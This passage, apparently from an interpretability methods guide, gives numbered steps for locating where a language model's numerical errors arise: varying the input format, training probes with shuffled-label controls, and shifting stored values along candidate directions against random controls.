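5. Change the input and the answer format while keeping the values fixed. If clearer inputs remove the errors, they probably arose before the number was stored. If the errors change with the format, the readout is a likely source. Without access to the model's vectors, the investigation ends here, and it can establish only that the answers are ordered.
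6. With access to the vectors, measure the distances between the averages and the noise around them. Train several kinds of probe, run each again with shuffled labels, and leave out values near the ends of the scale.
7. Compare the probe's errors with the model's answers on the same trials. Shared wrong numbers point to the store or an earlier stage, and a correct probe with a wrong answer points to the readout, unless the probe did the calculation itself.
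8. Write down which answers each candidate code predicts, then shift the stored value by one, two and five steps, swap it between runs and add noise at several levels. Use random directions of the same length as a control, and record every answer, including the unreadable ones. A graded value that the model uses should move the answer in proportion to the shift, and incomplete shifts should give numbers in between.
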